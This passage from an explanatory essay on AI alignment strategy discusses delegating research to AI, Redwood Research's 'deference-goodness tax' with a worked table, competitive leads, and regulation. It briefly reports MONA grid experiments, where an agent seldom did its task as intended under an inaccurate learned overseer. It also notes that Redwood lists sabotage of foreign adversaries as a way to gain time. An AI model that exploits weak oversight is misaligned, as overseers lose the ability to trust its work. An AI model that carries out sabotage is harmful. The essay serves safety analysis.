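He also expected short-sighted approval to work poorly when an action's value appears only much later. The MONA experiments tested a closely related idea. In the grid with the boxes, the agent nearly always did the task as intended when its overseer judged each step well, but seldom did so with a less accurate learned overseer. The loss of ability may therefore come mostly from the overseer's poor judgement rather than the short horizon, though results from a tiny grid are weak evidence about work that takes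 months.

Imitative amplification depends most on the unproven assumption that people can always break hard tasks into parts. Ought's experiments were too small, and their participants too inexperienced, to settle the question.

### The cost of refusing to delegate

Developers who delegate too little also fall behind their competitors. Redwood Research argues that as AI becomes more capable, people who refuse to defer to it will be at a disadvantage on more and more decisions. At first, people can keep the decisions they make best, such as those about strategy. Later, even asking people for advice may take too long.

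OpenAI's mathematics shows how quickly this could happen. At three hours each, the 372 results took the equivalent of about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If a specialist needed a 40-hour week to understand each one, all 372 would take almost 15,000 hours, or 13 times as long. A week is probably too little for some of them, such as the 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof also relies on two other new papers from the same release.

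In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in these papers could do new things with them, some practical. He takes this as a reason to keep human understanding central to the work, but notes that people could leave the understanding to AI as well. A laboratory that did so could build on the results immediately, while a more cautious one would still be reading them.

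Rohin Shah, in *rohinmshah's shortform*, compares delegating alignment research to hiring. He wants to hire people more competent than he is, because the work will probably be better. One risk is hiring someone whose work looks good only because he is bad at evaluating it. He thinks such risks are more severe with AI but need the same general approach. A manager who hired only people less able than herself would avoid some of these risks but get much less done.

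Redwood Research also warns against postponing the decision. Handing over control sounds more frightening than building a slightly better model, so developers may keep improving their models without working out how to hand over. If competition eventually forces them to defer to a model, it will be more capable and harder to check.

### The deference-goodness tax

Deferring safely also takes extra work. Redwood Research uses "deference-goodness" for the qualities, apart from general ability, that make an AI system good at managing its successors, such as sound judgement and skill at alignment research. The deference-goodness tax is the effort needed to keep each generation trustworthy enough to manage the next, as a share of the effort needed to make it more capable. If a new generation takes 100 units of research to build and another 50 to keep trustworthy enough, or within the "Basin of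 Good Deference", the tax is 50%.

When computing power is fixed, extra effort takes extra time. Suppose each generation takes every developer one month to build, and a careful developer starts two months ahead of a rival that makes no extra effort. Both build three generations.

| Tax on the three generations | Extra time | Careful developer's final position |
|---|---|---|
| 10% each time | 0.3 months | 1.7 months ahead |
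| 100%, then 50%, then 25% | 1.75 months | About a week ahead |
| 100% each time | 3 months | 1 month behind |
| 1,000% each time | 30 months | 28 months behind |

Redwood Research considers this whole range possible. The tax could be negligible if researchers find methods that keep working as AI improves, or the safety work could take ten times as much effort as improving the AI. The tax might be high if, for instance, developers trusted no single system and needed many different ones to check every piece of work.

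Redwood Research expects the tax to shrink eventually because advanced AI should make thinking plentiful. It thinks extra thinking, relative to extra computing power, helps safety work more than it helps work on general ability. But the total tax matters too, and a developer could run out of time before the tax became small. The developer could also reduce the tax by accepting more risk, and a close rival would push it to do so.

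A developer can start with a lead smaller than the whole tax if it gains time along the way. AI systems might help it gain time by helping to negotiate agreements, or by sharing safety methods that lead other developers to act more sensibly. Redwood Research also lists sabotage of foreign adversaries, which would bring serious dangers. In the third row of the table, the careful developer would need to gain a little over a month to stay ahead. It would need that time before the third generation, because its original two-month lead would be gone by then.

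### Could shared rules or a lead make up the difference?

A developer with a technical lead can absorb the extra cost of a safer method without anyone else's cooperation. If costs halve every six months, a six-month lead would cover a method that costs twice as much, while one that costs ten times as much would need a lead of 20 months. In 2018, Christiano doubted that the first developers of very capable AI would have much of a lead, because he thought AI almost as good as theirs would probably already exist.

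Developers also have to decide whether to use their lead to prepare the first AI systems they defer to, or save it so that those systems have time to work on their successors. Redwood Research expects that nobody will know how much time the systems will need, so developers will have to guess. Saving the lead doesn't help if the first systems are too flawed to use it well.

Shared rules would reduce a developer's need for a lead over its rivals, because every developer would take on the overhead of oversight. Christiano has said that competitive pressure is, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem. But he added that many people would rush to use AI even without rivals, because they want to be richer next year. He guessed that perhaps a third of the problem would remain without competition. Rules would therefore have to restrain customers and investors as well as competing developers.

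Rules are also harder to maintain when the safe method is expensive. On the same assumptions about cost, a developer that secretly abandoned a method costing twice as much would gain six months. Abandoning one that cost ten times as much would gain 20 months, so inspectors would have to be much better at catching cheats. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky dismissed the idea of rules strong enough to keep developers using a method with a millionfold penalty. He thought such rules would require worldwide surveillance by extremely competent and trustworthy great powers, and he saw no sign that the existing great powers fit that description.

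Rules and a lead over rivals could plausibly support a method that costs about twice as much, especially if only part of the training needs it. A tenfold cost would require an unusually large lead or an agreement that rivals could verify. Technical research helps in both cases by lowering the cost, which reduces both the lead needed and rivals' incentive to cheat. Christiano said in 2018 that 10% more research would be incredibly cheap, while an equally large change in how people behave would be an epic project.
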